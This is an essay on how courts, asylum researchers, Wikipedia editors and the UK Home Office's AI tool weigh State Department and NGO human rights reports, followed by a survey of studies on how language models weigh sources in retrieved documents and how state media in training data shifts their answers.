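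The judge still ruled against the Gramatikovs. He wrote that courts inevitably give the department's view considerable weight, and that anyone who wants to contradict it needs a highly credible independent expert. The family had their own suspicions, a 1992 newsletter, and a 1993 Amnesty report about an incident of police brutality. Neither document was current, and neither concerned communists holding on to power.

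Three years later, in *Galina v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000), Posner ruled the other way. A Russian Jewish secretary at a Latvian political party had found a 20-page list of Russians and Jews to be deported. Uniformed men later abducted her, tied her to a tree and told her to leave the country. The Board accepted that she had been persecuted but refused her asylum, because it thought the State Department's report on Latvia for 1998 showed that conditions had improved.

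Posner found no sign of improvement in the State Department's report on Latvia. The report said that Latvia generally respected human rights and had held a free and fair election in 1996. He called these statements opinions, not facts, and said their basis was obscure. He wrote that the department was naturally inclined to look on the bright side of friendly countries such as Latvia, so the Board of Immigration Appeals should read its reports with "a healthy skepticism" and stop treating them as "Holy Writ". He didn't think this report was a whitewash, since it was blunt about corrupt courts and deplorable prisons.

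Posner's most useful argument came from comparing the 1998 report with the department's own report from 1994, whereas the Board had compared it with Galina's testimony about 1994. He found no material differences between the two reports; the earlier one had also praised a free and fair election. But the Board accepted that Galina was persecuted in 1994, so the department could evidently write such a report while people like her were in danger. A similar report four years later was therefore no sign that the danger had passed. One missed case doesn't show how often the department misses such danger, but it was enough here because the government had to prove that Galina no longer had good reason to be afraid.

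That burden of proof explains much of the difference between the two rulings. The Gramatikovs had to show that their fear was well founded, and they offered almost no evidence. Once the Board had found that Galina was persecuted, the burden moved to the government, which offered only the country report. Posner seems to have distrusted the State Department about equally in both cases.

Later judges have cited the Seventh Circuit's *Gramatikov v. INS* (1997) both to support relying on State Department reports and to question them. In *Vladimirova v. Ashcroft*, the immigration judge cited it to treat the reports like an expert's opinion, entitled to "substantial weight". An opinion in *In re A-E-M-* instead quoted its warning about friendly countries.

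The judge in *Vladimirova* also noted that the department's report didn't mention the applicant's church. Judges keep having trouble with such omissions. In *Singh v. Garland* (2024), according to the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, an immigration judge decided that a man could safely move elsewhere in his country, partly because the reports didn't mention nationwide violence against people like him, although other reliable evidence in the record did. Appeals judges have been more careful. Lynch (2003), writing for the First Circuit in the case of a Coptic Christian from Egypt, rejected the idea that a country report must name an applicant or his family to be useful. Posner had warned in *Galina* that such brief, general reports may miss local dangers to obscure people.

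Judges also consider how recent a source is. In the Seventh Circuit's *Vaduva v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1997), a Romanian man offered a letter from a former US ambassador criticising conditions in Romania. The court gave the letter little weight because it was two years older than the State Department's report and predated the man's departure. It considered his best evidence to be an Amnesty report published a month before the department's.

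The First Circuit has noted that a person can still face a specific danger after conditions in a country improve overall. In that case, a Lithuanian asylum seeker submitted letters threatening to murder him if he returned, along with evidence from an expert who doubted the State Department's favorable view of his government.

Appeals courts mostly ask whether the decision below was reasonable, so these opinions can mislead readers about how much checking goes on. In *Melkumyan v. Bondi*, an Armenian case reproduced in FlawFinder's *FlawCheck Citator*, the Ninth Circuit accepted a decision that relied solely on general reports of changed conditions, because the agency had read them rationally and considered how the changes affected the applicant. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that appeals courts must defer to immigration judges on whether the harm an applicant shows is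 serious enough to qualify, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Must Defer to Immigration Judges on Asylum, Justices Say* (2026) reported. The ruling doesn't cover how judges should weigh a country report, but it leaves appeals courts less room to correct them.

The independent experts Posner wanted are also having a harder time. In *EOIR BIA Decision* (2026), the Department of Justice announced a Board ruling that expert opinions lose much of their relevance and reliability when they rest on anecdotal or inaccurate facts. The ruling is sensible up to a point, but where nobody keeps honest statistics, anecdotes may be all an expert can collect.

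### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights starts from different evidence. In *Saadi v. Italy*, decided in February 2008, it found that Italy would violate the ban on torture if it deported a man to Tunisia, where a military court had sentenced him in his absence to twenty years in prison for terrorism. The judges looked first at reports by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which described electric shocks, beatings and prisoners hung from the ceiling. They used the US State Department's report as corroboration.

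They also explained that they believed these reports because the authors had authority and a good reputation, the investigations were serious, and the conclusions agreed with one another and with many other sources. Italy had produced nothing to rebut them.

The judges were just as careful with evidence that pointed the other way. The Red Cross could visit Tunisian prisons, but it has to keep its findings confidential, so its public silence did not show that prisoners were safe. Some of the torture had also allegedly happened in police custody rather than in prison. When Italy asked for assurances, the Tunisian foreign ministry replied that Tunisian law protected prisoners and that the country had signed the relevant treaties. The court held that laws and treaties were not enough protection where reliable sources reported that the authorities were breaking them.

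In July of the same year, the court restated this reasoning as general criteria in *NA. v. the United Kingdom*, a case about a Tamil whom Britain wanted to return to Sri Lanka. Under these criteria, judges should consider a source's independence, reliability and objectivity. For a particular report, they should look at the author's authority and reputation, how seriously the author investigated, whether the conclusions are consistent, and whether other sources corroborate them. They should also consider whether the author has a presence in the country. Governments can learn a lot through their embassies, and UN agencies may learn even more because they have direct access to the authorities and can carry out inspections.

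A report also counts for more if it addresses the exact risk the court is considering. The judges agreed that a paper on Sri Lanka by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, deserved "substantive weight". They didn't treat it as decisive, because it was a broad survey of several ethnic groups and couldn't show what would happen to one man.

The evidence in that case illustrates why a source's presence in the country isn't sufficient. In August 2006 the British High Commission in Colombo wrote that the Sri Lankan authorities had a good computer system for tracking people through the main airport. In January 2008 it wrote that two of its own staff had never seen police investigators use a computer, and that the investigators at the airport wrote details in a notebook. The letters may describe two different agencies. But Britain wanted to return people, and the second letter made it seem less likely that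 the police would recognise them on arrival.

The Strasbourg judges ask whether other sources corroborate a report, but their criteria don't include whether those sources gathered the facts independently. The State Department often repeats what NGOs have found, so its agreement with Amnesty about Tunisia may have added less than it seemed to. On the other hand, Tunisia's government was on good terms with Washington, so the department's criticism was a statement against interest, which the court also didn't mention.

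### Country-of-origin information

Most asylum claims never reach the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Officials decide them using country-of-origin information (COI), research on conditions in the countries applicants come from. The EU's 2013 directive on asylum procedures required governments to get precise and up-to-date information from various sources, such as UNHCR and human rights organisations.

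The EU's asylum agency advises researchers to ask who produced a piece of information, for what purpose, how they got it and when. It sets no fixed ranking of publishers because it considers every source to have some agenda. Researchers should cross-check important claims against different kinds of sources. If the sources conflict, researchers should report the conflict rather than choose one account without saying so. They can include a claim that nobody else confirms if they add a warning. The guidance also fills the gap in the Strasbourg criteria by warning against "round-tripping", where secondary sources quote each other and nobody can find the original. Judges have their own guide, and a working group from seven European countries (Simma, Muls and colleagues) compiled the accompanying case law.

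The country of origin information (COI) database ecoi.net, which asylum researchers use across Europe, still hosts the US State Department's shortened human rights reports on 2024. Its notice, *USDOS publishes annual report on human rights for 2024* (2025), lists ten articles on how the reports differ from earlier editions and refers readers to an updated description of the department as a source. A researcher who opens the El Salvador entry can therefore find out how it changed if they also read the notice.

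American lawyers have gone further because they have to persuade a judge. The Board has generally called the reports reliable, in precedents from 1997 and 2007. The National Immigration Project's *Comparison Charts of 2023 and 2024 Department of State Human Rights Reports* (2026) sets the two editions side by side for several countries, so that lawyers can file the charts in court and preserve the issue for appeal. The comparison is close to Posner's method in *Galina*. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies offers lawyers an expert's declaration on the reports.

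*When the State Department's Human Rights Reports Become Political Tools* (2025), an immigration lawyer's blog post for the American Immigration Lawyers Association, advises colleagues to add NGO and UN reports, document what the department's reports omit, and challenge any decision that relies on the department alone. It also suggests arguing that the omissions themselves reflect a risk of harm, which goes too far for topics that the department dropped for every country.

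Asylum researchers made such comparisons before 2025. Common Dreams' *Report Details How Trump Downplays, Ignores Grave Human Rights Violations Around the World* (2020) describes one by the Asylum Research Centre, which found serious omissions and poorly supported claims of improvement in reports from the first Trump administration.

The State Department's background papers for immigration courts also cover Guatemala and Mexico. Elliot Young, a historian who has testified in more than 700 asylum cases, told the Associated Press that the papers were "reverse-engineered" to counter the most common kinds of claim. Judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, up from about 72% at the end of the Biden administration. The papers can't account for all of the increase, because the Trump administration also brought in military lawyers as judges and made it easier to dismiss claims without a full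 hearing.

### Wikipedia

Under Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, a source need not be neutral, unbiased or objective. An editor may use a biased source that checks its facts, but often has to name it in the sentence. "Amnesty International reported that guards beat prisoners" attributes the claim, whereas "guards beat prisoners" makes it in Wikipedia's own voice. Wikipedia's neutrality policy also warns editors against presenting an established fact as somebody's opinion. If every careful source agrees that a massacre happened, attributing the claim to Amnesty alone makes it look disputed.

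Editors also keep a public list of ratings for sources they have argued about repeatedly. Each entry summarises those arguments and links to them. Editors rate Amnesty "generally reliable" for facts, with a note that they may want to attribute its claims because it is an advocacy group.

Wikipedia editors rate state media outlet by outlet. They deprecated Russia's RT in 2020 for publishing disinformation, which rules it out for nearly everything except statements about itself. They treat China's Xinhua as usable for routine facts and for the Chinese government's own position, but not where that government has a reason to mislead. They rate Al Jazeera, which gets money from the government of Qatar, as generally reliable, although some editors see bias on certain subjects. Editors evidently give state ownership less weight than editorial independence and a record of accuracy.

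The Xinhua rating is the best model for rating the State Department's reports, because it varies with the subject and the publisher's stake in it. The list's weakness is that each rating depends on which volunteers joined the debate. They may share a political outlook, and a newcomer may struggle to overturn a settled entry.

### The Home Office's search tool

The British Home Office already uses a language model for part of this work. Its Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's country policy and information notes and its responses to information requests. A second tool summarises interviews with applicants. By November 2025 the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2025).

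The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a late 2024 pilot in which 50 caseworkers used the search tool and 30 worked without it.

| Search tool pilot | Result |
|---|---|
| Time saved per case | 37 minutes on average |
| Queries for which users found the information and references sufficient | 82% |
| Users confident that it represented the country notes accurately | 79% |
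| Users who would keep using it | 54% |

Reviewers who sampled the decisions found similar quality in both groups, but the pilot was small, the units weren't representative, and caseworkers logged their own times. Specialists checked every summary from the interview tool before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation describes no such check on the search tool's answers, so the accuracy figure for that tool measures users' impressions.

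The pilot measured the tool's accuracy against the Home Office's country notes, but nobody tested whether the notes were right about the countries. The Home Office both writes the notes and decides asylum claims. Because the tool uses only the department's own documents, an Amnesty report carries no weight unless a note already cites it. Three quarters of the users who answered the survey thought the tool could be improved, for instance by adding more sources.

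Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note before deciding, which should catch some errors. But a legal opinion described by EIN, a British immigration-law site, argues that both tools give the decision-maker new text, whereas an index would only point to existing text. A summary could soften a note's wording even if every citation was correct.

### What a model can copy

A model can apply many of these checks to a retrieved passage. It can check the date, separate what the author observed from what the author concluded, and judge whether the passage addresses the question. It can look up the previous edition, as Posner did, or check for round-tripping. It can also name the publisher in a few words. To do all this, the model has to search beyond the first passage it finds.

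The American practice of giving the State Department considerable weight until someone rebuts it is much harder to transfer to language models. It relies on an applicant, usually with a lawyer, who has a reason to look for the rebuttal and a chance to present it. Someone who asks a chatbot about Latvia may not know that the department has a reputation for going easy on friendly governments. If the model waits for an objection, it will defer to the department whenever the user doesn't know enough to object.

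Italy's silence in *Saadi* was likewise informative because Italy had lawyers, an embassy in Tunis and strong reasons to find contrary evidence. When a model retrieves five passages and none contains a rebuttal, that mostly reflects how it searched, so it has to look for the other side's evidence itself.

Courts also need a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, because they must either deport a person or not. A model that only answers questions can leave the matter open and estimate how likely each possibility is. A model helping a caseworker needs to account for who carries the burden of proof, since the same country report was enough to defeat a claim like the Gramatikovs' but not Galina's.

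Galina could also appeal. Wikipedia's readers can challenge a sentence on the article's talk page, where other editors will see the complaint. A chatbot's user usually has no such route and may never find out that the answer was wrong. In the British asylum system, a lawyer could in principle challenge a bad AI summary, but applicants don't learn that caseworkers used AI tools on their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*.

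## How do language models weigh official sources in the documents they retrieve?

Wikipedia editors who disagree about Xinhua can look up its rating, but a language model that retrieves two conflicting passages often has no written rule to follow. Its answer can depend on which source is named above each passage. Researchers can estimate how much weight the model gives a source by changing the name and measuring how much the answer changes.

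### An experiment with invented governments

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports the most direct test of government sources so far. The researchers used 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They invented both the facts and the sources, because a model may already have been trained on facts about real people and opinions about real newspapers.

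The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. A woman's eyes might be blue in one record and hazel in the other, with nothing to make either colour more plausible. The researchers then attached a source to each record, which could be a government agency (such as the civil registry of a fictional town), a local newspaper, a private individual, or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505. The model read both records and a question, and answered A or B.

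Models often favour an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders. They also asked every question without naming any sources, and compared the results:

preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. In a hypothetical example, a model gives "blue" a probability of 55% when the records don't name their sources, and 70% when the registry supports blue and a social media user supports hazel. Its preference for the registry over the user is the difference, 15 percentage points. The model's initial lean towards blue cancels out because it affects both figures. "Preference" means only this shift in probability, averaged over all the pairs.

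Every model gave more weight to a record with a named source than to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, governments ranked first overall, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. The models largely agreed on this ranking, with a Kendall's W of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users.

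Models that rank sources in the same order may still differ in how strongly they prefer one source over another. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government agency led a record with no source by 29.6 points but led a social media user by only 3.4. Most of the agency's advantage over the unsourced record seems to have come from naming any source at all.

When two equally plausible records have no sources, the right response is that nobody can tell which is correct. The researchers repeated the test with that answer as an option, and most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo models gave it a probability of 1.3% or less, whether or not the records had sources. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability without sources, 59%, but only 46% with them. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models, so the ranking didn't arise just because the models had been forced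 to pick a record.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model said it preferred the same source that it favoured in its behaviour, and the stated preference was usually stronger. In 38, it said it preferred the other source. What a chatbot says about how much it trusts the State Department is therefore weak evidence of how it will use the department's reports.

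### Repetition can outweigh authority

The researchers next set one government record against a conflicting social media version with extra support. They measured how much the extra support changed the answer, compared with a test where each side had only one record.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two separate copies of the record, from two different users | 33.9 points |
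| Two separate copies of the record, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the record, naming two users | 6.2 points |

When the social media version appeared in two separate copies, every model switched to it from the government's version. The second copy had almost the same effect whether it came from a different user, which is new evidence, or from the same user, which isn't. When the researchers listed both users above a single copy, the models stayed with the government's version.

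This is a serious weakness in a system that retrieves human rights reports, because their publishers often borrow from each other. If one NGO's figure appears in a State Department report, an Amnesty entry and a newspaper, the model may count it as three findings. A government can benefit in the same way when news sites reprint its denial.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. So the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to minimise:

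loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from those of the teacher, which always receives the version without repetition. The first term keeps the model's original preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a record appears twice. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the test used governments and social media users. The fine-tuned model also received an instruction to consider credibility.

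| Gemma-3-4B, in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government's lead over a record with no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the record with no source appears twice | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government's lead over a social media user | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the user's record appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. In both comparisons, the government's lead is now larger than the shift caused by repetition, so on average one extra copy no longer reverses the answer.

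The student learned to ignore a second copy, which is easier than working out whether two reports are independent. After training, it also treated two users with separate records more like two users named above one record, an arrangement that had little effect on the models. A model like this might undervalue real corroboration. In the earlier example with invented error rates, a second independent report raised the probability of abuse from 83% to 96%, and a model that gave that report little weight would miss most of the increase.

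### Agencies with nothing to gain

The invented agencies in the experiment had no stake in the facts they reported, such as a person's eye colour. A civil registry's job is to record births, so it is sensible for a model to favour the registry over a stranger on the internet. But when the State Department describes prisons in El Salvador, a government is judging a partner that holds prisoners for it. The experiment can't show whether models distinguish these cases. A model that treated them alike would give the summary on El Salvador as much weight as a birth registry deserves. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking of sources suits every context and that special interests can capture or lobby institutions.

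The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards. The largest has 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They had to answer with a single letter or number, without reasoning first. A chatbot can do better by reporting both versions and saying who published each.

Source preferences show no sign of fading as models improve. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models and found stronger preferences in the larger ones. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found stronger preferences in newer models within the Qwen and Llama families. Neither team studied government reports.

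### The same text under another name

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a label-swap test, which shows a model the same text under different source names. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others named an AI system or a person, sometimes with a nationality.

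When the statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90% for most combinations of models. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6 points, and its agreement fell by about 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position.

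That explanation suggests that the model isn't biased against Chinese authors in general. On the war in Gaza, the same model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that models may react to how well a statement fits its source. He tested this by attributing the same policy arguments to sources with different politics and collecting 2,976 ratings from six systems. GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. A fixed preference for one group would have produced the same gap for both arguments.

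A model that marks down a source for saying something unexpected would discount statements against interest, which deserve extra weight, including the State Department's account of torture in Saudi Arabia. Loi saw the opposite in an earlier exploratory run, where Claude Sonnet 4 gave a proposal to loosen Germany's borrowing limits a higher score when it came from a well-known fiscal conservative. His larger test had no version without a source, so it can't separate a penalty for one group from a bonus for the other. It also had models judge the strength of arguments, but a source's interests matter more when deciding whether to believe a factual report.

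Khan and colleagues found similar results with real news stories. They gave models three articles on each of 3,855 events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked the models to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the choices. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and kept choosing articles under those outlets' names even when the text came from a right-leaning outlet. Telling the models not to be biased made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

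Models can also choose a worse result because it comes from a site they favour. Song and colleagues had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse result about 2% of the time. Hiding the site names weakened the preference. So did supplying missing details about the items, which suggests that the models had been relying on the site's reputation when details were missing. If models treat country reports the same way, short and vague official summaries would benefit most from their source's reputation.

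Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, started with questions that models had answered correctly and added a note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. A single note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of the eight models. Reducing a model's tendency to agree with its user had much less effect on its deference to sources, so developers may need to address that deference separately. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that models gave more wrong answers, and were more confident in them, when the person endorsing the error had more expertise.

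An authoritative source doesn't always make language models more likely to accept a claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), attributing clearly false claims to the World Health Organization moved all four models tested towards accepting them. But when claims were stated in absolute terms, a more authoritative source moved the models further from accepting them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how models weigh paired State Department and NGO reports on the same country. The nearest benchmark, *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), uses 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances limit their rights, written using UN and NGO reports. It measures whether 15 models give advice that those people could follow. The models never saw the reports, so the results don't show how a model chooses between two publishers.

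### Which sources AI search products cite

A model can weigh a report only after a search system finds it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several products. Government and institutional sites received roughly 7% to 9% of the citations in both GPT-4o-mini with web search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. GPT-4o-mini cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries. An official report can therefore reach an answer through a Wikipedia article, where an editor may have added the attribution that a model would have left out.

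The same study found that GPT-4o-mini used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", when it could search. Google's summaries used 60% fewer than GPT-4o-mini did without search, but search may not explain all of that difference because the models come from different companies. Less hedging is reasonable if the sources settle the question, but it hides disagreement when the sources conflict.

AI search products also differ in which sources they cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that news sites received about a fifth of the citations from OpenAI's search models but less than a tenth from Perplexity's and Google's. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers questions about commercial brands, ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations to the brands' own websites, compared with 17% for Gemini. A company describing its own product has a stake in the description,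 much like a government describing its own prisons, but the data on brands don't show whether ChatGPT relies as heavily on governments' accounts of themselves.

The language of a question may affect whether AI systems favor state media over commercial outlets. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) found no preference for state-controlled outlets in answers to English questions. When people asked in their country's own language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received fewer. Russia and China account for most of the difference between native-language and English answers, and Carragher and Carley caution that the native-language data are too limited for firm statistical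 claims.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) supplied four older models with articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Retrieving articles from one country's outlets moved answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments often write for foreign readers.

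The researchers then pooled articles from all the countries claiming a territory. The models' answers became more consistent across languages, but they agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard. Across all the tests, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Wikipedia's own articles raised it in 7 of 8, though this result means less because Wikipedia was also the standard. Still, the pooled result is a reason not to assume that a model given every government's version will find the truth.

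Two people can also get different sources for the same question. Many chatbots keep notes about their users, and Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how those notes affect answers about the 2026 US midterm elections. Across six models and 3,000 trials, only the notes changed, not the search results. When a note said the user liked a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. A model might therefore rely on the State Department for one user and avoid it for another when both ask about the same prison.

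### Giving a model credibility scores

A developer could try to control source weight by giving every source a score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with a simple formula:

ranking score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant results in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes a similar system that grades sources from A to E, with F for sources it can't judge, and adds the grade to the similarity score instead of multiplying the two.

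These methods work well when each publisher is equally reliable on every subject, but poorly when a source's reliability depends on the subject. If all government documents share one score, the State Department's passages on Saudi torture get the same boost as its summary on El Salvador, even though the passages go against the department's own interest and the summary favours a US partner.

Even when a source's reliability score is learned from experience, it can hide poor reliability on a particular topic. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a source's score according to users' feedback on the answers. Suppose a ministry makes 960 claims about routine matters, of which 950 are right, and 40 about its allies' prisons, of which 10 are right. It is right 96% of the time overall, but 25%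 of the time on prisons. A single learned score would be close to 96%, and few users know enough about foreign prisons to correct it.

Developers can also put the score in the text that the model reads, but models differ widely in how they respond to such numbers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often models adopted a source's wrong answer after reading that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

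| Model | "20% reliable" | "50% reliable" | "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A model should give far more weight to a source that is right 90% of the time than to one that is right 20% of the time, unless it is already sure of the answer. GPT-5.4's results may have stayed steady because it was already sure. Qwen's results are harder to defend, since it followed the source about a quarter of the time regardless of the stated accuracy. A developer who attached the same accuracy score to a State Department report would get different behaviour from each model.

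The simplest alternative is to tell the model to ignore the publisher. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), telling models that process both images and text to weigh only an article's evidence and disregard the outlet cut the outlet's influence by 89%. Khan's team had much less success telling models not to be biased, perhaps because that instruction was less specific, though the models and tasks also differed.

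But a model should consider the publisher when it can't check a report for itself. As Loi argues, when a claim rests on testimony, the evidence includes who is speaking and what they stand to lose by saying it. A model that ignored the publisher couldn't discount the State Department's reassurance about El Salvador or give extra weight to the department's description of torture in Saudi Arabia.

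## What do official sources do to a model through its training data?

During pretraining, a model can learn a government's claims from pages that never mention the government, and it then can't take the government's interests into account when it weighs those claims.

The most thorough research on this problem is about China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies on whether governments that control their media also influence language models, including American ones.

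### Chinese state media in the training data

AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so the researchers started with CulturaX, an open training set that draws on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and the second about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

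A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Even among the weakest matches, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%, whether one text was copied from the other or both from a common source.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the training set. Among documents that named a leader or a political institution, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

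The researchers note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web but Wikipedia's text only from Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

To test whether commercial models had been trained on the same material, the researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it closely reproduced the second half. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

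So the phrases were almost certainly somewhere in these models' training data. The rates don't measure how much state media the companies used, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model was most likely to memorise. Reciting a slogan also doesn't show that a model treats it as true.

### Adding scripted news to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model that Meta had trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same period, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English training in following instructions.

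Each version of the model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's, so a score of 50% would mean no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

That figure counts how often the answers changed, but not how much. In one example, the change was large. The base model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on other state-controlled news described a hybrid system, and the version trained on web pages still described China as autocratic.

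This is the only study of the six in which researchers changed the training data themselves, so it is the best evidence that official text *causes* more favourable answers. All three sets had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. The second set covered similar events, so the extra effect probably comes from how officials wrote the scripted articles rather than from their subject matter.

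The size of the effect in Llama is a poor guide to its size in commercial models. The articles came at the very end of Llama's training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Llama's training data also had almost no other Chinese text to balance them. The researchers give a similar warning in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for general readers in Good Authority.

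### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence of the same effect. In the Llama experiment, Chinese news had affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If it had affected commercial models the same way, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favorable when someone asks in Chinese.

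Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. They saw both answers in one language, so they couldn't tell which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

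The researchers then extended the test to more models, with a language model as the judge.

| Model | How often the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The pattern also held for questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These tests show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may praise China out of patriotism. English writing about China may be unusually harsh. Or the companies may have put more effort into correcting their models in English.

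The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Most of a model's training text in Turkmen, for instance, probably comes from Turkmenistan. The researchers asked political questions in each national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' yearly press freedom index.

The less free a country's press, the more a model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The result held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison instead of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China instead of the country itself, so these languages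 don't simply make a model more positive about every government.

This is still a correlation. Countries without a free press also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, which could affect a model in other ways. Their citizens may be afraid to criticise the government even on private blogs. That would be government influence too, but a developer couldn't remove it by taking state media out of the training data.

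Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. That seems right, because state media text is in the training data, it can change a model's answers, and commercial models behave as one would expect if it had changed theirs. How much of the difference between languages comes from state media is unknown.

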